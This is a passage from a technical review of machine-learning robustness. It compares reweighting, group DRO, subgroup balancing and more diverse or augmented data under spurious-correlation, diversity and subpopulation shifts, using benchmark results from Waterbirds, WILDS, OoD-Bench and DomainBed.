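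These estimates are rough because quite different parameters can fit the same curve. In another experiment, Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews per genre to choose each genre's share of a larger collection. On average, these shares gave a lower worst-group error than equal or proportional shares, without raising average error. But for a new training set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% across ten pilot samples.

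### Which errors more samples can reduce

Before filling a quota, a developer would want to know why a group's error is high. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the gap between two groups into the same three parts that Zietlow and colleagues later used for faces:

$$\text{gap} = \big|(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)\big|$$

Here $N$, $B$ and $V$ are the noise, bias and variance in each group. More samples mainly reduce variance. A group can have high variance because it has few samples or because its members differ more from one another. In the second case, the group would still have higher error even if both groups had the same number of samples. A difference in bias suggests that the model is too simple to fit both groups, so the developer should change the model. Noise is what the recorded variables can't predict. If survival in intensive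 care depends on a blood test result that nobody recorded, neither adding 10,000 patients without that result nor reweighting the groups will remove the error.

When the measure is the error rate, variance reduces error on examples where a model's typical prediction is wrong, because an untypical prediction is then the right one. Suppose most models trained on some dataset classify a waterbird in a forest as a landbird. More samples with the same spurious correlation would make the models agree more consistently on the wrong answer, so the error on that photograph could rise. Reducing this error requires samples that break the correlation, or larger weights on the existing samples that do.

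Chen and colleagues suggest estimating how much more data would help by training on subsets of increasing size and extrapolating each group's error. If a group's error is 30% with 500 samples, 20% with 1,000 and 15% with 2,000, it seems to be approaching 10%, so more samples are worthwhile. More samples are not worthwhile if the errors at those sizes are 31%, 30.5% and 30.25%. In practice, the level at which the error will settle is hard to estimate, because the curve is still mostly falling at ordinary sample sizes. Separating bias from noise is even harder. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that both are defined relative to the best possible classifier, which is usually unknown.

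### Groups whose share hardly matters

For some groups, removing all of the group's samples from the training set barely changes accuracy on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models on random subsets of four datasets, then fine-tuned them on sets of fixed size. They raised one group's share of the fine-tuning set from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. They then fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share and averaged the two groups' slopes. A slope of 10 points means that accuracy on a group is about 10 points higher when all the fine-tuning samples come from it than when none do. The table gives slopes for some of the attributes they tested.

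| Slope in balanced accuracy (points) | Fine-tuning all layers | Fine-tuning the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Skin images: source dataset | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Online comments: mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Skin images: patient's sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays: front or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays: patient's gender | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays: patient's race | −0.3 | −0.2 |

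They attribute the differences to the distance between groups in the pretrained network's latent space, the features it computes just before the final layer. If X-rays of men and women with the same diagnosis have nearly the same features, a final layer fitted to men's X-rays will also work for women's. If front and side views have very different features, the model needs examples of both.

Alloula and colleagues prove one half of this latent separation hypothesis. Let $\varepsilon$ bound the total variation distance (one minus the overlap) between the two groups' features for each label. For any two final layers fitted to the same features, the accuracies on group $a$ satisfy

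$$|\text{Acc}'_a - \text{Acc}''_a| \;\le\; 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|$$

where the last term is the difference in overall accuracy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the group shares can move a group's accuracy by at most 10 points. The theorem guarantees that well-mixed groups are insensitive to their shares, but not that separated groups are sensitive.

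In the clearest test, a model classifies red or green handwritten digits as even or odd. Removing one colour from the fine-tuning data made almost no difference, but removing the digits below 5, or those from 5 up, sharply reduced accuracy on the missing digits. The feature distance between the digit groups was 0.17, about twice that between the colours. All four groups were equally common, and the model was equally accurate on them at the start, so neither rarity nor initial accuracy explains the result.

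The donkey example assumes that snow differs enough from sand for a model to fail there. Missing variation matters when the label depends on it, as with an unseen digit, but may be harmless when the network already ignores it, as with an unseen colour. Neither group's share of the data would have shown which case applied.

On the real datasets, separation and sensitivity were also correlated, with coefficients from 0.33 to 0.93 when Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned all layers or trained from scratch. With two large pretrained X-ray models, balancing the data by view or imaging procedure raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by gender or race barely changed it.

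The evidence for a causal link is weaker. When the researchers added a penalty that pulled the groups' features together, the slope fell from 1.0 point to zero, but overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. The measured distance fell only from 0.995 to 0.87, at which the theorem guarantees nothing. The researchers also measured distance one feature at a time and took the average, which can be far smaller than the distance the theorem requires, the one between the full distributions. Some rival explanations also fit the comments data well, where a group's initial accuracy and its class balance each correlated with sensitivity at above 0.9 in absolute value.

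*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) added whole data sources to the training set in an intensive-care study and found no significant relationship between the change in a group's share of the data and the change in accuracy on that group. Each new source also differs in other ways, so this is weaker evidence about shares than an experiment that changes only the shares.

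These findings are consistent with the large gains from balancing on Waterbirds, because most of the attributes here have no strong spurious link to the label. In Waterbirds, the small groups are small because they are exceptions to such a link.

### Unbalanced mixes that do as well as balanced ones

Even where the groups' shares affect accuracy, they may not need to be exactly equal. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which every sample has a label $a_1$ and an attribute $a_2$, each either $+1$ or $-1$. Each $a_n$ produces its own features, which follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_n$ or $-\mu_n$ and covariance $\Sigma_n$. The separability $m_n = \mu_n^\top \Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n$ measures how easy it is to infer $a_n$ from its features.

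A linear classifier gives the attribute's features a relative weight $\tau$ and shifts its threshold by $b$. Its accuracy on a group is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 + s\,\tau\, m_2 + a_1 b}{\sqrt{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $s$ is $+1$ if the attribute agrees with the label and $-1$ if it doesn't. In Waterbirds terms, a positive $\tau$ means that the classifier uses the background, which helps on the usual combinations and hurts on the unusual ones. The training mix determines $\tau$ and $b$, because the classifier is the one with the best accuracy on that mix.

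Pan and colleagues set both separabilities to 2 and calculated adjusted accuracy, the mean of the four group accuracies, for $49^3$ training mixes. The balanced mix reached 0.921 and the 90th percentile was 0.918, so about one mix in ten came within 0.3 percentage points of the balanced mix.

Some unbalanced mixes match the accuracy of balanced groups. For example, if waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and 90% of each are photographed on land, the groups have shares of 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%. The background doesn't help distinguish the birds, so the best classifier ignores it, just as it would with balanced groups. In this model, a link between attribute and label or an imbalance between the labels harms accuracy, but the rarity of an attribute does not.

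Adjusted accuracy also makes a mild imbalance look more harmless than it is. With equal classes and the same separabilities, the formula gives these results:

| Training samples whose attribute agrees with the label | Adjusted accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 65% | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| 95% | 84.1% | 70.9% |

At 65% agreement, accuracy on the worst groups is 2.5 points lower, but average accuracy is only 0.3 points lower because gains on the usual combinations offset most of the loss.

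A more basic limitation is that the model assumes unlimited samples, so its classifier is the best one for the training distribution. It therefore ignores the error that comes from learning the 5% groups from 56 photographs. The model describes the effect of wrong proportions well, but leaves out the effects of too few samples and missing variation.

Pan and colleagues trained networks on 343 mixes for each of four image and text datasets. On a version of Waterbirds, the best tenth of mixes reached 95.9% to 96.6% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the balanced mix. Under the theory, other mixes can equal the balanced one but not beat it, and picking the best of 343 single runs tends to favour lucky ones. Three repeated runs of the best mixes gave 95.4% to 96.5%, which still supports the claim that other mixes can do as well as the balanced one.

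They also use the formula to decide which group to enlarge next, following the gradient of adjusted accuracy instead of moving straight towards balance. This gave worst-group accuracies 1.4 to 12.2 points higher after 15 steps from three unbalanced starting points on each dataset. They chose those starting points because the theory predicted a large advantage, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

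Their resampling experiment shows that balancing groups exactly can reduce worst-group accuracy. The training set had 9,000 images in groups of 1,124, 28, 6,404 and 1,444. Repeating images until every group had 6,404 meant using each of the 28 about 229 times, and worst-group accuracy fell from 37.6% to 36.6%. Repeating the smallest group's images only until it had 857, or about 31 uses of each, raised accuracy to 54.1%. The best target for weights therefore depends on how many distinct samples a group has. An advocate of diverse data would find it more telling that 54.1% is still poor.

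### When the groups record the wrong attribute

All these calculations assume that someone has defined suitable groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the groups are based on the wrong attribute. In one of their four datasets, the task is to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from chest X-rays. In the training data, whether a patient has a pacemaker matches the diagnosis for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. The test data has no such link.

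A developer who finds different accuracies for men and women might balance the data by sex. This leaves the link within each sex as strong as before, because a weight for women applies equally to women with and without pacemakers. The other datasets (digits, faces and online comments) have the same structure. The table gives results for the second attribute, such as sex, averaged over all four datasets and over group DRO and resampling.

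| Groups used in training | Lower accuracy of the two sexes (or equivalent) | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sex and diagnosis | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Pacemaker and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| All three | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Grouping by sex did no better than grouping at random, even though the aim was to help the sex for which the model performed worse. Grouping by pacemaker and diagnosis did help, because it gave more weight to patients whose pacemaker status and diagnosis disagree. Adding sex to these groupings improved results further. After balancing by pacemaker and diagnosis alone, one sex still supplies only a fifth of those patients.

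The researchers also calculated how close reweighting by each grouping could bring the training mix to the test mix. Reweighting by sex cannot reduce the initial divergence of 0.527, while reweighting by pacemaker and diagnosis can reduce it to 0.113, and using all three attributes can reduce it to zero. Across the datasets, the lowest divergence a grouping could reach correlated with test performance, with absolute correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. The calculation requires knowing the test mix and every relevant attribute, which developers rarely do.

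Choosing the right attribute to group by mattered much more than using finer groups or perfect labels. Splitting the groups further made no significant difference, and group labels with more than 10% errors reduced the benefit without removing it. Finer groups could still matter where they capture a relevant difference. In the study of group shares, for instance, results were insensitive to the ratio of white to non-white patients, but a finer division by ethnicity might still affect them.

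If nobody has recorded which patients have pacemakers, a developer can't give the unusual patients more weight as a group or deliberately collect more of them. Collecting more data still has one advantage over reweighting, because a broad random sample from a place where the link is weaker would include such patients without anyone having to identify them. Filling a quota of women from the same hospital probably wouldn't include them.

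### Quotas and within-group diversity

A quota fixes how many samples come from a group, but not which ones. Like the minimax theorems, the scaling law treats $n_g$ as the number of independent draws from the whole group. If a developer meets a 25% quota for donkeys with 2,500 photographs from five beaches, $n_g$ is 2,500, but the effective sample size may be about six by the earlier calculation. Rolf and colleagues themselves call the number of samples an "imperfect proxy" for representation.

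Advocates of reweighting can cite the evidence that exact balance is often unnecessary as an argument against expensive quotas, but it also weakens the case for weights that aim at balance. If the share of women in a set of X-rays doesn't affect accuracy, giving women more weight won't help much either.

The advantage of better sample allocations over reweighting can support the case for more diverse data, but meeting a quota for each group does not ensure diversity within it. A group has the same size and share whether it contains 500 photographs of donkeys on five beaches or one photograph from each of 500 places. To distinguish these datasets, a developer has to record where each photograph was taken and test the model on places missing from the training set.

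## What benchmarks show for each type of shift

Benchmarks for distribution shift compare many methods on the same training and test data, and some test on hospitals, cameras or places that are missing from the training set. An overall ranking can mislead, because a method that works well when group proportions change may not help at a new hospital. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, therefore measured how each dataset's training and test data differ before comparing methods.

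### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues separate the features that determine the label, such as a bird's shape, from all other features, such as the background. Let $z$ be a value of one of these other features, with distribution $p$ in the training data and $q$ in the test data. Diversity shift adds up the values that occur in only one of the two, a set they call $\mathcal{S}$:

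$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

Correlation shift covers the values that occur in both, a set they call $\mathcal{T}$, and measures how much their link to the label $y$ changes:

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

Both measures run from 0 to 1. The square root stops values that are rare in either dataset from contributing much.

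Suppose every training photograph shows a bird in a forest or on a lake, while 20% of the test photographs show birds in car parks. Only the car parks count towards diversity shift, which is half of 0.2, or 0.1. Diversity shift would be 1 if the two datasets shared no backgrounds.

For correlation shift, suppose that half of the photographs in each dataset show land and half show water, and that the two kinds of bird are equally common. The bird matches the background in 95% of the training photographs but only 50% of the test photographs. For each background, the probabilities of the two labels therefore change by 0.45 each, or 0.9 in total. This total is multiplied by the square root of the product of the background's shares of the two datasets, which is 0.5, to give 0.45. The correlation shift is half the sum over both backgrounds, or 0.45.

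These measures don't directly show which remedy to choose. Car parks that appeared only in the training data would raise diversity shift just as much, although every test case would have corresponding training samples. Both measures would be zero if night photographs rose from 10% of the training data to 50% of the test data with the same mix of birds, even though a model might have learned little from so few training examples. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the distinction and describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift.

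Nobody has a list of the relevant features for real images, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training images from test images and then estimate the distributions of the features it uses. They checked this method on coloured digits, where they could set the link between colour and label. As they made this link in the test data more like that in the training data, the estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to zero. Diversity shift stayed at zero until they turned the test digits blue, which raised it to 0.93. Most of the existing datasets they measured had mainly one kind of shift.

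### How the algorithms ranked on each

Ye and colleagues then compared ordinary training with 15 other algorithms. Four datasets had mainly diversity shift. Two of these, PACS and OfficeHome, test models on visual styles missing from training, such as sketches. Terra Incognita uses images from wildlife cameras at new sites, and Camelyon17 uses tissue slides from a new hospital. Three datasets had mainly correlation shift: Colored MNIST, a modified CelebA, and NICO, which has photographs of animals and vehicles.

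On each dataset, an algorithm gained a point if its accuracy was above the error bar for ordinary training and lost a point if its accuracy was below it. The table gives the totals for some of the algorithms.

| Method | What it does | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | Hides the features the network relies on most during training | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | Penalises differences between the domains' features | +2 | −1 |
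| SagNet | Reduces reliance on image style | +1 | −2 |
| Ordinary training | Minimises average loss | 0 | 0 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to the group with the highest loss | −1 | +1 |
| VREx | Penalises differences in loss between domains | −1 | +1 |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of samples | −2 | −1 |

Every algorithm that beat ordinary training under either correlation shift or diversity shift did worse than ordinary training under the other. Group DRO did better under correlation shift and worse under diversity shift, as expected from the theory of reweighting.

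The accuracies behind these scores are less impressive. Group DRO's point under correlation shift comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where it reached 32.5% against 29.9% for ordinary training. Both are below the 50% that guessing would give, because the link between colour and label reverses in the test data. Group DRO gained only 0.3 percentage points on CelebA and lost 1.1 on NICO. Under diversity shift, it lost 5.8 percentage points on the wildlife cameras but gained 0.5 on the new hospital.

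The scoring rule also does not account for the size of a difference. The error bar for ordinary training on PACS rounded to 0.0, so SagNet received a full point there for a lead of 0.1 percentage points. RSC, one of the two best methods under diversity shift, averaged 71.1% on those four datasets, compared with 70.5% for ordinary training.

Almost all of these algorithms use the existing samples as they are. The ranking therefore suggests that better training methods can achieve very little under diversity shift, but it doesn't show whether more varied samples would do better.

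### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues include the case that both of those measures miss, in which an attribute is rare in training but has no link to the label. They distinguish four types of shift:

- Spurious correlation, where an attribute predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data.
- Attribute imbalance, where some attributes are much rarer in the training data than in the test data.
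- Class imbalance, where some labels are much rarer in the training data than in the test data.
- Attribute generalisation, where the test data contain attributes with no training samples.

They derive these types by splitting an input $x$ into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which determine the label, and attributes $a$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

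If the core features behave the same way in training and testing, only the attribute factor and the class factor $P(y)$ can cause failures. In Waterbirds, about 95% of waterbirds but only 5% of landbirds appear on water, so the attribute factor multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 19 when the background is water. There are also 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so the class factor multiplies the odds of "landbird" by 3.3.

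Yang and colleagues say the attribute factor also causes the harm from attribute imbalance. But if the same share of photographs of each kind of bird were taken at night, say 10%, that factor would be exactly 1 for night photographs, however small the share was. The harm would then come from having too few samples of night scenes.

Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models, using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. They also balanced the training of a network's features and its final classifier separately, to find out where balancing matters. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ordinary training.

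| Change in worst-group accuracy (points) | Balanced features | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlations, this supports Kirichenko and colleagues' claim that ordinary training learns good enough features. Yang and colleagues conclude that the claim fails for other shifts, which would need a better feature extractor. Their evidence under attribute imbalance is a small gain of 1.1 points.

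Results for individual algorithms and datasets look similar. The last column is the last-layer retraining method of Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Shifts present | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Resampling | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6 | 68.3 | 74.1 | 73.7 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Attribute and class imbalance | 41.7 | 74.7 | 74.3 | 75.8 |
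| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4 | 64.1 | 66.8 | 63.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | Attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 67.4 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| ImageNetBG (changed backgrounds) | Attribute generalisation | 76.8 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 74.4 |
| Living17 (new kinds of animal) | Attribute generalisation | 27.7 | 31.1 | 31.4 | 26.3 |

The gains on CheXpert are enormous, at over 30 points, while the two datasets that have only attribute imbalance show almost none.

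However, the models in this table had no attribute labels in training or validation, a setting Yang and colleagues chose as the hardest and most realistic. Without these labels, group methods can only use classes as groups, so "group DRO" here protects the worst-performing class but can't favour a rare attribute within it. With group labels, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO gained 11 points on MultiNLI. The flat results under attribute imbalance are therefore stronger evidence that these methods need attribute labels than that reweighting fails.

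The tests of attribute generalisation have a similar limitation. On both ImageNetBG and Living17, three class-weighting methods matched ordinary training to one decimal place, probably because the classes in these datasets are already equal in size, so every weight is 1. The results are consistent with the argument that weights can't supply missing attributes, but equal weights don't test that argument. Living17 is also a partial exception to the general pattern, since group DRO and resampling gained more than 3 points there. Another method, which retrains the classifier with weights, reached 33.1%.

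### New hospitals and camera sites

Koh and colleagues built the WILDS benchmark, which includes one dataset where only the groups' shares change and several where the test data come from new sources. They compared ordinary training with group DRO and with CORAL and IRM, two methods meant to make a model behave the same way in every domain. CORAL penalises differences in the means and covariances of the domains' features, while IRM penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between domains.

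| Dataset and what changes in testing | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments: group shares | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Tissue slides: new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Wildlife cameras: new sites | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Cell images: new laboratory batches | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Satellite images: later years | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

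The figures are percentages. They are accuracy on the worst group for the comments, accuracy on the worst region for the satellite images, and average accuracy for the slides and cells. The camera figures are macro F1, which combines precision and recall and counts every species equally.

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on the comments by 14 points, but this was still 22 points below the 92.2% average accuracy of ordinary training. It did worse than ordinary training on all nine other WILDS datasets, including five not shown here. When the test hospital is new, group DRO gives the most weight to the training hospital with the highest loss, which may not resemble the new one at all.

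The gains of CORAL and IRM on the comments are also evidence for reweighting. Koh and colleagues attribute these gains to the way they implemented both methods, which drew more samples from the minority groups.

Koh and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of more diverse data when they replaced part of the training set in some datasets with samples from the test domains. Ordinary training's score rose from 29.9% to 39.8% on the cell images, from 32.3% to 48.6% on the satellite images, and from 49.6% to 63.3% on photographs of wheat fields, where the test fields are on other continents. The number of samples can't explain these gains, because the training sets stayed about the same size. These are best-case results for adding varied data, though, since developers rarely have samples from the places where they will use a model.

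Some performance gaps between groups have causes other than a shift. Koh and colleagues also used records of New York police stops to train models to predict whether a pedestrian had a weapon. The models did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up over 90% of the stops. Training a model specifically on the groups with the worst results didn't narrow the gap. They attribute the gap to noisier data, possibly caused by biased policing, and neither reweighting groups nor adding more diverse samples would fix that noise.

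Shifts can also combine. In the satellite images, the difference between regions appeared only when Koh and colleagues tested on later years. A developer who compared the regions on images from the training period would have found little reason to rebalance them.

### Weights, augmentation and pretraining under controlled shifts

Wiles and colleagues created the shifts themselves, so they could vary one at a time. They chose a label and one other attribute in each of six image datasets, four of them synthetic. In the training set, they correlated the two, made some attribute values rare, or removed some values. The test set always contained every combination equally often. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods.

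The plain networks in this comparison already sampled rare combinations more often. Gains over the ResNet baseline therefore show what a method adds to reweighting, but not how much reweighting itself contributed.

The best method depended on the type of shift. Under spurious correlation, learned augmentation was most consistently the best. It uses CycleGAN, an image-translation network, to change one attribute of an image while keeping the rest the same. When some attribute values were rare in the training data, pretraining on ImageNet did best. When some were missing, pretraining and a standard set of image alterations did best. Methods that adjusted sample weights during training helped little, if at all.

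These rankings combine very different datasets. Pretraining helped a lot on the synthetic image datasets but not always on the two real ones, which contain tissue slides and wildlife camera photos. For tissue slides from an unseen hospital, the best methods were augmentation and DANN, which trains a model to use features that don't reveal an image's domain. Random colour changes lowered accuracy on the slides but were essential on two other datasets.

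Augmentation by hand-made rules also did poorly when the whole training set was small, while pretraining and learned augmentation still worked well. Results also depended on which attribute was the label. On images of simple coloured shapes, every method named the colour perfectly when the shape was unseen, but naming the shape when the colour was unseen was harder. An attribute with no training samples is therefore not always a problem, as Alloula and colleagues also found with the colours of handwritten digits.

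These results favour adding more varied samples, since augmentation often improved on a baseline that already corrected the group proportions. But it did not help consistently enough to justify choosing it without testing it on the shift in question.

### A small gain from weights on DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a collection of image datasets, to test models on unseen domains, such as cartoons after training on photographs. According to Ye and colleagues, the first comparison on DomainBed covered fourteen algorithms and seven datasets, with an extensive search for good settings, and ordinary training beat most of the algorithms.

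A more recent result seems to contradict the view that weights don't help with new domains. Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, report a gain of 0.7% on DomainBed from weighting samples by difficulty. Their method needs no groups. It aims for a low loss under the worst distribution $P'$ that is close to the training distribution $P$:

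$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P' :\, \text{KL}(P' \,\|\, P) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{P'}[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $z$ is a training sample and $\rho$ limits how far $P'$ may move. The worst such distribution weights each sample in proportion to $\exp(\ell/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ controls how much the weights differ. At $\lambda = 1$, a sample with a loss of 2 gets about 6.7 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.1. Kumar and colleagues cap the weights so that outliers don't dominate.

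Like any other reweighting, this method can't add cases missing from the training data, because the divergence is infinite for any $P'$ that puts mass where $P$ has none. If it helps on cartoons, it must do so by changing what the network learns from the existing samples.

The 0.7% gain on DomainBed could plausibly have little to do with domain shift, because Kumar and colleagues designed the method to improve generalisation overall. With a small $\rho$, the objective is close to the average loss plus a penalty on the variance of the loss, which makes a model less dependent on its particular training set. They report larger gains on tasks with no new domains: 1.01% on ImageNet and 1.94% on the GLUE language tasks.

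Kumar and colleagues' gain is also small. In Ye and colleagues' experiments on PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, which test on unseen domains in the same way, the error bar for ordinary training alone was as large as 0.9 points. Koh and colleagues gained 10 to 16 points by including training samples from the test domains. Kumar and colleagues also measured their gain over FRR, which had already beaten ordinary training, so it doesn't measure what weights alone add to ordinary training. Their result shows that weights can help on new domains, but it doesn't contradict the claim that weights leave most of the problem unsolved.

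### Why benchmark scores are hard to compare

The same method can score very differently on the same dataset in different papers. On the tissue slides of Camelyon17, ordinary training reached 70.3% accuracy in Koh and colleagues' experiments and 94.7% in Ye and colleagues', a difference of 24 points. No other algorithm differed from ordinary training by more than 11 points in either set of results. Ye and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and used their own image augmentations, so the choice of network, pretraining or augmentation apparently mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On CelebA, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 57.6% in Yang and colleagues' main table but 79.7% in Idrissi and colleagues'.

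Such differences come partly from how researchers choose settings and decide when to stop training. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared several rules for selecting a model with an ideal rule that picks the one with the best worst-group accuracy. Selecting by average validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the ideal rule's on average, and 30.9 points below it on CheXpert. Selecting by accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels, reduced the average gap to 1.8 points. Earlier results from Idrissi and colleagues suggested that group-labelled validation data can account for part of a method's apparent lead.

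Ye and colleagues chose settings for Colored MNIST and CelebA using data from the test distribution, because high training accuracy often means low test accuracy when a correlation reverses. A developer without data from the test distribution can't select a model this way, so the scores on those datasets are probably optimistic.

For new domains, researchers disagree about which validation data to use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better results on DomainBed when they chose models using validation data from the training domains. Koh and colleagues found that data from other, unseen domains worked as well or better on WILDS. They suggest the results may differ because WILDS has more domains.

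Few researchers repeat their experiments often enough to detect small differences. Ye and colleagues and Yang and colleagues ran each final comparison three times, and Wiles and colleagues five times. In Koh and colleagues' runs on the tissue slides, the standard deviation was 6.4 points for ordinary training and 7.3 for group DRO. Even with ten runs of each, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 3 points, so group DRO's deficit of 1.9 points could easily be chance. The 14-point gain on CivilComments, where the standard deviations were 3.6 and 2.0, is much less likely to be chance.

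Worst-group accuracy also leaves out false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct). For example, if 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, a model that finds 30 of them and wrongly flags 19 healthy patients has a precision of 61%. If giving ill patients more weight makes the model find 45 of them but wrongly flag 95 healthy patients, accuracy on the ill group rises from 60% to 90%, while precision falls to 32%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm false alarms do.

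### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer results on spurious correlations follow the earlier pattern. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) starts with a loss that targets the worst group and adds a penalty when the classifier relies on directions in which the average features of groups with the same label differ. On a version of the coloured digits, worst-group accuracy was 30.9% with ordinary training, 72.2% with resampling, 73.1% with group DRO and 73.6% with the new method. On MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs, the figures were 82.6%, 85.6%, 85.6% and 86.7%, in the same order.

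So resampling alone achieved most of the improvement on both datasets. On Waterbirds, the new method beat resampling by 13.5 points, but Park and colleagues took the resampling figure from earlier experiments. Other researchers have reported much higher accuracy on Waterbirds with simple weights.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, study text from several sources when the link between source and label changes. For example, a model might look for mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes from two hospitals. They measure the link as

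$$\log \alpha = \log \frac{P(Y=1 \mid Z=1)}{P(Y=1 \mid Z=0)}$$

where $Y = 1$ means that a note mentions drug abuse and $Z$ is the hospital. If 40% of notes from one hospital and 10% from the other mention it, $\log\alpha$ is 1.39. If the rates swap after deployment, it becomes −1.39, and a model that uses a hospital's writing style as a clue will make many errors.

Tan and colleagues tested 19 algorithms, including resampling, group DRO and last-layer retraining. They found that ordinary training fails under this kind of shift, and that removing the link between source and label from the training data remains a strong baseline. Resampling can remove that link without new notes. Both hospitals appear in training, so the finding does not extend to notes from a third hospital.

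These newer experiments don't settle whether the pattern holds for current pretrained models. Park and colleagues used ResNet-50 and BERT, which date from the 2010s. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently as the pretraining dataset grew from the standard ImageNet to a larger version and then to the even larger SWAG. Better pretraining could therefore shrink the gap that reweighting has to close. The larger datasets are also more varied, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of size.

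## Whether augmented and generated samples supply the missing diversity

New photographs can be expensive or impossible to get, so developers often make new samples from the ones they have. The obvious objection is that a sample made from existing data seems to hold no new information. Let $S$ be the training set, $S'$ a set that a program makes from $S$ and some random numbers, and $\theta$ an unknown fact about the world, such as what donkeys look like in snow. The data-processing inequality then gives

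$$I(\theta; S') \le I(\theta; S)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If every donkey in $S$ is on a beach, no amount of cropping or blending reveals anything more about donkeys in snow.

The inequality assumes that the program contains no information about $\theta$, which is often false. A developer who pastes a donkey onto a snowy field and keeps the label "donkey" adds the fact that snow doesn't change the species, which the 50 beach photographs could not establish. A generator can also add outside knowledge if its makers trained it on other pictures, including some of snow.

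The inequality also limits only an ideal learner that uses all the information in its data, which real networks don't do. Undersampling discards information but still raises worst-group accuracy because it changes the balance of the groups. Augmentation can help for the same reason, so a gain in worst-group accuracy doesn't by itself show that the new samples added diversity.

### LISA: blending samples across domains

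LISA, a method from Yao and colleagues, changes the balance and the content of the training set at the same time. It needs a label and a domain for each sample. The domain can be an attribute, such as the background, or a source, such as a hospital.

1. Draw a batch of samples, and draw a mixing ratio $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution.
2. With probability $p_{\text{sel}}$, pair each sample with one that has the same label but comes from another domain. Otherwise, pair each sample with one from the same domain that has another label.
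3. Blend the inputs and labels of each pair: $x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$ and $y_{\text{mix}} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$.
4. Update the model on the blended samples.

In Waterbirds, blending two waterbirds from different backgrounds gives an image labeled "waterbird" whose background is part lake and part forest. Blending a waterbird and a landbird that are both in forests gives an image with a forest background whose label depends only on $\lambda$. For text, the method blends the internal representations of a pretrained language model because sentences themselves can't be averaged.

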